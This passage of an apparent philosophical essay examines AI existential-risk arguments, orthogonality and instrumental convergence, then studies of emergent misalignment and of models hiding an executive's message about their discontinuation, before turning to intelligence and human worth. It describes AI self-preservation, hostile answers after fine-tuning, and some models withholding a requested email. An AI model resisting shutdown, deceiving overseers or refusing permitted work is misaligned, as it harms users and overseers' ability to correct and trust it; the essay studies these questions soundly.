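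People can harm nature and each other through poor planning or through indifference. Suppose the owner of a fishing fleet becomes so good at finding tuna that hardly any are left. If he wanted to go on fishing, he planned badly, and Legg and Hutter would agree that he was less intelligent than he seemed. But he may have meant to sell his boats and retire before the fish ran out. Calling him stupid would then suggest that he needed to think harder, even though he had planned well and simply did not care what happened to the tuna or to the people who would have caught them after him.

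## What the definition does in arguments about superintelligence

The owner of the fishing fleet planned well and did not care whom he hurt. The best-known argument that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity imagines a machine with the same combination of skill and indifference, but with far more skill than any person has. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

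- Premise 1: AI may realistically become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
- Premise 2: An agent can have any goals, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: AI of this kind is therefore an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon think both premises are true. But they think "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

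### How the argument works

The first premise goes back at least to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, explained how machines might get so far ahead. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

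Hutter quotes a version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about speed. In this scenario, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and programs as good as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although the laws of physics would end the process before speed became infinite. Hutter warns that an explosion of speed may not be an explosion of intelligence. If everything in a simulated world sped up equally, including the minds in it, its inhabitants would notice no difference.

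The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent with any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" here means that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions along the two axes of a graph. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess computers, which differ greatly in skill but all have the same goal. They take "more or less" to allow for paradoxical cases, such as an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent. Bostrom's most famous example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

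Besides these two premises, the argument needs instrumental convergence to explain why a machine built to make paperclips would hurt anyone. This is the idea, developed by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and later extended by Bostrom, that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent will usually achieve more if it continues to exist, acquires resources, improves its abilities and keeps its final goal unchanged. In Russell's example, a machine that has to fetch the coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The paperclip machine would have a reason to take the metal and energy that people need, and to stop anyone who objected.

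These claims rely on different descriptions of intelligence:

| Claim | What "intelligence" means in it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Ability in every human intellectual activity, including designing machines |
| Superintelligence would escape control | Performance far above the human level in virtually all domains of interest |
| Orthogonality | Skill at finding means to a given goal |
| Instrumental convergence | The same skill, applied to the world at large and not just to one task |

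### The charge of equivocation

An argument equivocates if it depends on a word whose meaning changes between premises. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feather is dark, because "light" is used in two senses. Müller and Cannon think the argument about AI equivocates on "intelligence" in the same way. In their view, people imagine an agent with general intelligence in the first premise, like themselves but cleverer. In the second, they imagine an agent with only instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal but never reflects on it.

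To repair the argument, a defender has to use the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same, so the second premise looks false. A defender might say that the machine could not reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so the defender needs a substantial new argument.

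Müller and Cannon next consider instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play the board game Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realises that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its play. But to realise this, the computer has to consider a wider situation than the chess game. They call this moving between frames and connect it with the frame problem.

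Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may likewise decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its view enough to threaten humanity would stop before considering whether its goal is a good one.

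To make the difficulty vivid, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved Go program. According to the standard argument, it can work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would improve them too. But ten other thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible to it:

- It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery.
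- The machine is responsible for what it does.
- World domination would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate rights.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing the opponent would hurt her, so the machine should avoid it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.
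- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- It is better for overall utility to be as high as possible than as low as possible.

Müller and Cannon see no good reason to draw the line there. They admit that there may be a continuum between purely instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection, and that designers might find a middle way. They also accept that a purely instrumental AI could cause very serious damage if someone designed or used it badly.

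They consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They think anyone who relies on this should say so and defend it. The other is that the machine might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They doubt that this is possible, and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the Go machine still has a strong motivation to win at Go.

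### Häggström's reply

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since ethics is one of the domains in which it would surpass people. He also accepts that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he defines an AI's goal as what its actions aim at. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but he thinks it would rarely revise its final goal.

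If the paperclip machine considers protecting ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. While it is deciding, its standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so the machine usually keeps it.

A purely instrumental agent can change its final goal, but only when the change serves its old goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip-maximizing machine and tells it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

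Häggström distinguishes two senses in which the fourteen thoughts could be "accessible" to the Go machine. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true. All fourteen are weakly accessible, because people can consider them and the machine can do whatever people can. A thought is strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. More intelligence can make a false thought less accessible in this strong sense, just as a cleverer agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

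He then argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false from the Go machine's point of view, where negative utility means winning fewer games. This is the weakest part of his reply, because Müller and Cannon were talking about what is good or bad for people. A machine that took their sentence to be about Go would have misunderstood it, and a superintelligence ought not to make that mistake.

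His answer is better when he spells out the sentence as a claim about pleasure and suffering. The machine can know that killing everyone would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering and still not care, because its goal is to win at Go. Similarly, a historian can know which foods a religion forbids and still eat them.

The example of the general also supports Häggström's position more than Müller and Cannon's. She gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, so she is still choosing means to an end she has not questioned. "General" intelligence can refer to the ability to find means in many kinds of situation, or it can include the ability to judge ends. A machine needs the first ability to be dangerous, and the goal-achievement definition already covers it, since Legg and Hutter require success in a wide range of environments. AlphaGo is harmless because it lacks this breadth.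 Müller and Cannon have not shown that breadth requires the ability to judge ends, so I don't think their charge of equivocation succeeds.

We can always describe a goal afterwards that fits what someone did, as with Maria's higher goal of doing whatever she concludes is worth doing. Häggström therefore overreaches when he suggests that all intelligence is instrumental on the grounds that he cannot think of any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip machine could not come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that it would then have had a different goal from the start. He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals like the machine's are possible.

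### Saying "capability" instead

Many defenders would say that their argument doesn't depend on what we call intelligent. A machine might become much better than people at scientific research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. It could have almost any goal, and if that goal conflicted with ours, we might be unable to stop it. This version of the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". The philosopher David Chalmers did something similar in 2010. According to Hutter, Chalmers avoided defining intelligence by arguing that many mental capacities go along with it, and that if those capacities explode, intelligence may explode too.

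This restatement is a good reply to critics who say that a machine without understanding or feeling would not really be intelligent, because such a machine could still defeat an army without knowing what a war was. It also removes the praise implied by the word "superintelligence", which can make people expect wisdom or kindness. Müller and Cannon should mostly accept the restatement, since they agree that instrumental AI could do great harm.

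But the restated argument needs more evidence, because a machine's capability is always at something in particular. The word "intelligence" suggests instead a single quantity, so that a machine with a great deal of it would be good at everything. An intelligence explosion requires skill at AI research, while escaping human control might require deceiving people or acquiring money and computers. The machine would also need to notice what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation, an ability critics had accused the definition of ignoring. A machine could be brilliant at one of these and poor at another, so a defender of the argument has to show that each ability is likely and that they are likely to occur together.

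Heylighen thinks that this last requirement rules out the catastrophe, because a machine that judged every step by its effect on one goal would have to consider far too many possibilities. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A paperclip machine that set out to eliminate every obstacle would have to plan for termites, rust, tree roots and meteorites as well as people, and for the ways its plans might interfere with one another.

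Yet computers beat every human at chess without examining all those sequences. They aim to win, and use rough estimates to decide which moves to examine. A machine with one final goal could have many such rules of thumb, as a ruthless businessman does. It would only need to eliminate enough obstacles to beat its opponents. Heylighen's calculation is a good argument against a machine that works everything out perfectly, but the argument about risk doesn't depend on a machine of that kind.

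He is more convincing when he says that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in subjects such as markets or the weather, where chance and missing information limit what anyone can predict. A program also can't learn much about the world just by rewriting itself. It has to observe and experiment, which takes time. These limits make a sudden leap to near-omniscience less likely, but they don't show that people would keep up with a machine that could run many experiments at once.

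### Whether a truly intelligent machine would be good

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the critics' view of intelligence. They say that if real intelligence includes judging ends, a really intelligent machine would choose good ends, and we would have less to fear from it.

The easiest way to reach this conclusion is by definition. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines that would maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that measured happiness by counting smiles and filled the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard and others have objected that reducing happiness to smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. They may be right about how to use the word "intelligence", but a machine that is unintelligent in their sense could still fill the universe with smileys if it had enough of what Aristotle called cleverness. It might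 even know exactly what its designers meant by happiness and still pursue what its training had taught it to pursue.

To reach the conclusion by argument, a defender needs some controversial philosophy. Häggström treats this case separately, and admits that it could defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon. He lists three requirements:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what those truths are. (Philosophers more often use this name for the view that moral statements can be true or false.)
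- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what is right will act accordingly.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical about it. The third requirement is the hardest to accept. Many philosophers who call themselves internalists claim only that someone who judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it, which a stronger motive can outweigh. Someone who sincerely believes he ought to visit his mother may have some motivation to go but still stay at home to watch football. In "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?" (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that people who infer from moral realism and internalism that superintelligent machines would be moral misunderstand what internalism implies.

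Even if all three requirements held, people would be safe only if morality favoured keeping them alive. Bostrom considers the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A moral superintelligence might then rearrange all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which it would convert almost everything it could reach but leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Müller and Cannon say there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that position.

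Häggström deals with the uncertainty by using probabilities. Some chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. For example, someone who gives the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, and thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is false and none if it is true, should put the overall risk at 7%. Häggström also mentions the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflecting machines might settle on any of several stable sets of goals. Designers would then have to start a machine close enough to a good set for its reflections to lead there.

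Human history gives little reason to rely on intelligence alone to ensure good behavior. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Hermann Göring scored 138, and the average was well above 100. IQ is not the whole of intelligence. People with higher IQs commit fewer crimes on average, but that tendency allows for terrible exceptions.

### Evolved values

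Heylighen offers a different reason for expecting intelligence and values to go together, one that doesn't depend on moral truth. In living things, he argues, knowing and valuing evolved together because both help an organism survive. An animal's eyes pick out food, danger and places to hide, and largely ignore the rest. If values direct an animal's attention, it could not lose them all and remain equally intelligent.

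Heylighen says that natural selection favours selfishness, and that competition for food and mates explains why some animals, including people, want to dominate others. He thinks AI has no such drive, because people select it for being useful to them. He thinks the greater danger is that it will please its users too much, for example by encouraging someone's delusions.

Heylighen also thinks that language models absorb human values from the texts they learn to predict. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably add something like "morally wrong", because that is what people write. Similarly, a model asked to design a highly efficient paperclip factory would not suggest using human flesh as raw material. He puts the probability of that at zero, since almost nothing in the training texts would make it a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality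 thesis does not apply to these systems.

This is a reasonable explanation of why ordinary chatbots usually give decent answers. It also corrects the idea that engineers first build a neutral intelligence and then give it a goal. But people have written about cruelty and revenge as well as kindness, and a model that can predict a villain's next line has learned how villains talk. And according to the idea of instrumental convergence, a machine doesn't need an evolved drive to resist being switched off, only a goal that it can't achieve when it is off.

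### What further training does to values

Researchers can test whether values and capability vary independently by changing a model's behaviour and checking whether its abilities change too. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. They then tested the model on eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers advocated wiping out humanity or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

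Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the insecure code was for educational purposes. The educational examples taught much the same skill as the harmful ones, but the apparent reason for writing insecure code was different, and that seems to have changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

A model that has become worse at everything might also give worse answers about ethics, so Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured behaviour and capability separately. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, making 104 combinations. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, excluding questions on the topic each model had been trained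 on.

They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If a model misbehaved at a rate r before training and r′ afterwards, the shift is:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The researchers tested capability with science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following tasks. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets.

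| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Four of the models became clearly worse behaved while their capability changed by less than two points. For twelve of the datasets, the researchers also trained copies of the models on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies hardly changed. This is fairly strong evidence that training can alter how a model treats people without making it much less capable. Ministral's result is harder to interpret because that model also lost capability.

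Not all eight behaviours reflect values, since a model that makes up facts may simply have less factual knowledge. The researchers used other AI models to judge the answers and ran the training only once for each combination. They also left incoherent answers out of the scores, which the trained models gave more often, so the remaining answers may not be typical.

Model size didn't clearly predict how much behaviour changed. The two newest models changed least, but two models are too few to establish that better models retain their values more. Qwen3.8-27B may also have barely changed because the training method altered only part of it.

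These experiments contradict Heylighen's view if he means that a model cannot lose its decent values and stay capable, but they also partly support him. If a model's values were a separate list of goals, training it to write bad code should have changed only the goal about code. Instead, many kinds of bad behaviour appeared together. One explanation, still disputed, is that the model had learned from human writing what a malicious character is like, and the training strengthened that character. The resulting attitudes are unpleasant but recognisably human, very different from a single-minded drive to make paperclips.

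### Looking for instrumental convergence

A model might misbehave because it is pursuing an outcome or because something in the prompt triggers the behavior. The difference matters because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that choose means to an end. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

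The researchers gave 23 models opportunities to do things people would disapprove of, and collected 628,653 responses. In one scenario, a model sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers varied twelve features of the scenarios. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent with a plan, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with people's and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about how to behave.

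Strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' misbehaviour about equally well. When giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had a large effect, it nearly always increased misbehaviour. But whether misbehaving would work made little difference. An agent that cared only about results should not bother to hide a message from an executive who will see it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences, though they warn that the models may not have noticed whether misbehaving would work, which was often less obvious than the other features.

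Strategic features did not become more or less important overall as the models became more capable, but more capable models tended to respond more to a conflict of goals. In one scenario, however, the newest Claude models "misbehaved" by not sending an urgent email the user had asked for, and often asked for clarification instead, which could be ordinary caution.

The researchers usually saw no misbehaviour at first, so they had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared. Some models also said they thought they were being tested. The study covers models up to about the end of 2025, so it is not a reliable guide to the most capable systems of late 2026. The researchers say it provides no direct evidence for or against instrumental convergence, which nobody has yet turned into a precise prediction about what a language model will do.

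### A possibility and a forecast

Bostrom's thesis is a claim about which minds could exist, not a forecast of which minds people will build. The image of two axes at right angles can mislead readers, because many know "orthogonal" as a word for "uncorrelated". Two traits can occur together in almost every case and still be separable in principle. For example, a first-rate cook could hate her customers, but someone hiring a cook can't infer from this how likely the next applicant is to do so.

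Orthogonality is quite secure as a claim about what is possible. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some goals are impossible for a highly capable agent, and the Moral Realism Tall Order is the most serious attempt to do so. Heylighen's account of evolution does not refute it, because it describes how minds have developed so far. Emergent misalignment supports orthogonality over a modest range, since the same model can have noticeably different values with similar abilities. No experiment has tested orthogonality in minds far more capable than people.

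The possibility of an intelligent but unkind machine is an answer to anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be kind, but it doesn't show that an unkind one is likely. Some people argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly have a bad goal, because there are vastly more possible goals than goals compatible with human survival. This would follow if designers picked a goal at random. But they try to make systems that people will want to use, and they start by training them on human writing, which makes a sole devotion to paperclips very unlikely. Designers can still fail to get the behavior they intend, as the program that went round in circles in the boat race shows, and Betley and colleagues changed a model's character unintentionally.

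A forecast therefore needs evidence about how people train AI systems, how well they can check the results, and what happens to a system's values as it becomes more capable. Neither the goal-achievement definition nor a richer one that includes wisdom provides that evidence. Someone who accepts that a powerful machine could have the wrong goal may think a catastrophe very unlikely or very likely. Even a small chance of such a machine may justify great caution, just as Maria checks the gas every night although she has almost never left it on.

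## What the definition does to ideas of human worth

A machine could be perfectly safe and still make people wonder about their own importance. Suppose a program plans Maria's menus, does her accounts and works out what will cheer up her brother, all better than she can. Critics of the goal-achievement definition fear that people would then reason their way to a bleak conclusion:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
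|---|---|
| Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. | The definition |
| Intelligence gives humans their standing. | A view in ethics |
| Machines will achieve goals better than humans. | A forecast about technology |
| So humans will count for less. | The claims above, plus assumptions about how standing works |

The definition doesn't address a being's standing, meaning how much its interests count and what others may do to it. Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent a score but doesn't determine what anyone owes the agent. The definition does make the forecast easier to defend, because it puts people and machines on one scale and leaves out consciousness. Nobody has to show that a machine feels anything before ranking it above a person.

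Even someone who thinks that intelligence gives people their standing needs two more assumptions to conclude that a more intelligent machine would lower it. Standing has to keep rising with intelligence instead of levelling off once a being has enough, and one being's standing has to fall when another's rises. A clever machine wouldn't make Maria's brother less intelligent, just as a tall neighbour wouldn't make him shorter. He might still lose out if he and the machine both needed electricity during a shortage and somebody allocated it by comparing their intelligence scores.

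Broadening the definition of intelligence to include wisdom or emotional skill, as critics often ask, wouldn't stop people from inferring worth from intelligence. If emotional skill were part of what gives people their worth, language models' high scores on emotional intelligence tests would count in the models' favour. The harm comes from the claim that people's worth depends on their intelligence, however intelligence is defined.

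Few people defend the whole inference. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes Larry Page, a founder of Google, coming close to it in an argument with Elon Musk at a party. Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of speciesism for wanting to protect humans from it. But in Tegmark's account, Page objected to treating minds as inferior because they are made of silicon, which is compatible with counting people and machines equally. The critics worry mostly about people half believing the inference without arguing for it, and they can point to a long history of that.

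### Ranking people by intelligence

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) asks what people have used the idea of intelligence for. Aristotle claimed in the *Politics* that some people are fit from birth to rule and others to obey. In his view, the rulers have reason. He thought men had more of it than women, and people who work with their minds had more than people who work with their bodies. He called anyone who lacked it "a slave by nature".

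For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans usually justified power by descent or divine right, and Christians valued piety above cleverness. Cave thinks Aristotle's argument came back in the seventeenth century. Republicans wanted talented rulers in place of hereditary ones, and colonial powers needed a justification for conquest and slavery. By calling the people they conquered mentally inferior, Europeans could claim that those people were unfit to govern themselves and that taking their land was a duty.

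A change in how people thought about the mind made this easier. Earlier writers had often treated the mind as something every human being has completely, whereas "intelligence", a word that became common only in the late nineteenth century, is something people have more or less of. The English scientist Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability is inherited, and he also coined the word "eugenics" for the project of breeding better people. Eugenicists made intelligence tests their main tool for deciding who should have children.

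During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank what he called race groups, with northern Europeans at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. In his data, immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher, and he concluded that the more recent immigrants came from inferior stock. He should have suspected the tests, which rewarded familiarity with American life. One question asked whether Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food.

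In 1930 he withdrew the analysis and wrote that his study was "without foundation". By then, according to Cave, it had contributed to racial segregation and to stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as the Nazis were gaining strength. Its effect on the laws is disputed. In 1983 the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the congressional debates and found that legislators had hardly mentioned the tests.

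Cave wants people to notice that calling someone intelligent praises them as well as describing them, which makes intelligence a thick concept. He doesn't ask anyone to stop using the word, and he doesn't think this history discredits intelligence testing. He finds the old assumption in a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Frank Wilczek, who wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that people in the eighteenth century gave much of the credit to hard work and thrift, and that even Galton thought great achievements took zeal and effort as well as ability.

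The ranking may still have effects. Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues found in 2015 that academic fields whose members believe success takes brilliance have fewer women and Black Americans. This is a correlation, but it fits Cave's view that people still associate raw intelligence with white men.

People have acted on the claim about standing, with terrible results, so the critics did not make it up. But none of those people used the goal-achievement definition. Brigham relied on test scores, which Legg and Hutter criticise for reflecting a particular culture. Like Legg and Hutter, though, the army psychologists hoped to give each mind a single number, and people can easily mistake a ranking of minds for a ranking of worth.

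Cave is more speculative when he turns to AI. He suggests that affluent white men talk most about the danger of superintelligence because their group has long justified its position by appealing to its intelligence, and so has the most to lose. This may help explain who is worried, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger.

### Work that someone will pay for

The goal-achievement definition doesn't favour any goals over others. But the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter favours some goals, because it compares machines with people only at "economically valuable work".

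When Maria cooks lunch for a customer, she does the kind of work this definition uses to compare people with machines, but cooking the same lunch for her brother apparently doesn't count, because nobody pays for it. Prices also depend on who has money. A cure for baldness may earn more than a treatment for a parasite that blinds poor farmers, and a machine that found the baldness cure would then have done more economically valuable work in this sense.

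The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care and housework, as much as two billion people working eight hours a day. Women do about three quarters of it. The charter's phrase "economically valuable" could be read to include this work, since economists can value a mother's work by what it would cost to hire someone else. But that estimate only measures what a nanny would earn, not how much the mother matters to her child.

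People also move quickly from claims about work to claims about intelligence. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), a news report on the charter, quotes the definition and then explains that OpenAI "wants to make machines smarter than people". OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* similarly describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans".

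However, the charter defines a kind of machine, not human worth, and its promise that AGI will benefit "all of humanity" includes people who never earn anything. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps that mission but does not repeat the economic definition. Altman hopes AI will help everyone achieve their goals and let most people live more meaningful lives.

So the charter ranks tasks, and it ranks people only if we add the belief that people are worth what they can earn. Unfortunately, that belief influences daily life more than any belief about intelligence does. Many countries choose immigrants partly by salary, and strangers at a party ask each other what they do for a living. Someone who has come to judge herself by her pay, which is a form of value capture, may well feel worthless when a machine takes her job.

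### The Vatican on people and functions

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, objects to both the definition and the ranking of people. It first questions an assumption behind much talk about AI, that "intelligence" means the same thing for people and machines. In a human being, it says, intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas people call an AI system intelligent if it gives appropriate responses, however it produces them. The note's example is the Turing test, which considers only how well a machine performs particular intellectual tasks and leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity and people's moral, aesthetic and religious sensibilities. The note concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

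Its own account of intelligence includes an artisan's ability to see a form in raw material and a friend's knowledge of the right thing to say. Human intelligence grows through a body and a personal history, and people can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. In its fullest sense, intelligence includes savouring what is true, good and beautiful, and being open to life's ultimate questions.

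In paragraph 34, the Vatican warns that equating human intelligence too closely with AI "risks succumbing to a functionalist perspective", which values people for the work they can perform. The Vatican holds that a person's worth depends on a dignity that comes from being created in the image of God, not on skills, achievements or success. An unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering all keep this dignity, even if they cannot exercise their abilities.

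With the word "risks", the Vatican is warning about what people will tend to do. It doesn't claim that a functional view of intelligence implies a functional view of human worth, and the first doesn't imply the second. A surgeon can judge a colleague's hands entirely by what they do without thinking that a man who has lost his hands is worth less. Brigham's readers make the warning plausible, but the Vatican gives no evidence that thinking of AI as intelligent leads people to a functional view of human worth.

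Its criticism of the Turing test is also a little unfair. Turing let the judge ask about anything, and in his 1950 paper he imagined a judge questioning a machine about the wording of a sonnet. The judge can therefore test a machine's creativity and how it talks about feelings, but not whether it feels anything.

The note also calls intelligence an essential aspect of how humans are made in God's image, which creates a more serious difficulty. If that image gives people their dignity, someone with very little intelligence might seem to have less dignity. The Vatican answers that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature, whether a person exercises it well or poorly. This answer protects everyone's dignity, but it depends on accepting that a person shares in a capacity she may never be able to use.

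### An encyclical on dignity

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on AI from May 2026, says more about dignity. He distinguishes four senses of the word:

- Moral dignity is about how a person chooses and acts.
- Social dignity is about a person's living conditions and the respect that others show.
- Existential dignity is about how a person perceives the worth of his or her own life.
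- Ontological dignity belongs to every human being simply for existing and for "having been willed, created and loved by God".

Moral, social and existential dignity can grow or shrink, but nothing can reduce ontological dignity. Nobody earns it or has to justify it. Leo calls it infinite because God's love is infinite and unconditional.

These distinctions are useful even to people who don't share his faith. If a machine takes over Maria's restaurant, she may lose other people's respect and then her belief in herself. These losses are real, but someone who draws the bleak conclusion mistakes them for a loss of worth.

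Leo XIV says no single definition of AI is possible, but people should not equate AI with human intelligence. AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence and often surpass it in speed. They don't have bodies, feel joy or pain, or understand what they produce, and they don't know "from within" what love, work or friendship means.

He also explains how a narrow idea of intelligence might do harm. When efficiency becomes the final measure of value, people are tempted to see themselves as projects to optimise. If they measure everything by intelligence, it can crowd out affection, commitment and relationships, much as one species can upset an ecosystem by expanding at the expense of others. If people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept the idea that some lives are less useful, desirable or worthy, and demand sacrifices from the most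 vulnerable.

Leo's statements about machines are hard to reconcile. He admits that even the designers of AI systems have only a limited understanding of how the systems work, and that scientists do not yet know the systems' internal representations. In the next paragraph he states flatly that the systems don't feel or understand. He may be right, but he can't have learned this by examining the systems, so he has to rely on the idea that understanding requires a body and a life, which people who hold a functional view reject.

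The history of eugenics supports his warning about perfecting people. But medicine also treats many limits as defects, and few short-sighted people feel insulted when an optician corrects their sight. Bostrom argued in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that people could recognise the dignity of enhanced beings without taking any away from ordinary humans. He pointed out that Western societies had already extended full moral status to women and to people of other races. His argument answers the claim that recognising dignity in some must leave less for others, but it doesn't address Leo's worry about how people behave when they feel superior.

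An atheist can agree with a good deal of both documents, because only some of their claims need theology:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People have worth because God made and loves them. | Theology |
| This worth is infinite. | Theology |
| Human intelligence reaches its fullest form in openness to God. | Theology |
| Worth doesn't depend on ability or achievement. | Theology in these documents, but some secular philosophers defend it too |
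| AI systems don't feel or understand. | Philosophy of mind, and facts about the systems |
| Treating AI as equivalent to human intelligence leads people to value one another by their work. | Psychology and history |

Belief in a God who loves everyone equally gives a simple reason why all human beings have the same worth, and such a reason is surprisingly hard to find without that belief.

### Disability and equal worth

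The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that people could be equals because they share an ability, even if some have more of it than others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside although some are nearer the centre. In the same way, he argued, everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a plan of life is owed equal justice.

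On Rawls's view, a superintelligent machine might have the same moral standing as people, but it would not outrank them. This blocks the bleak conclusion for most people, but not for those who lack the required capacity, and Rawls put off the question of people who lack it permanently.

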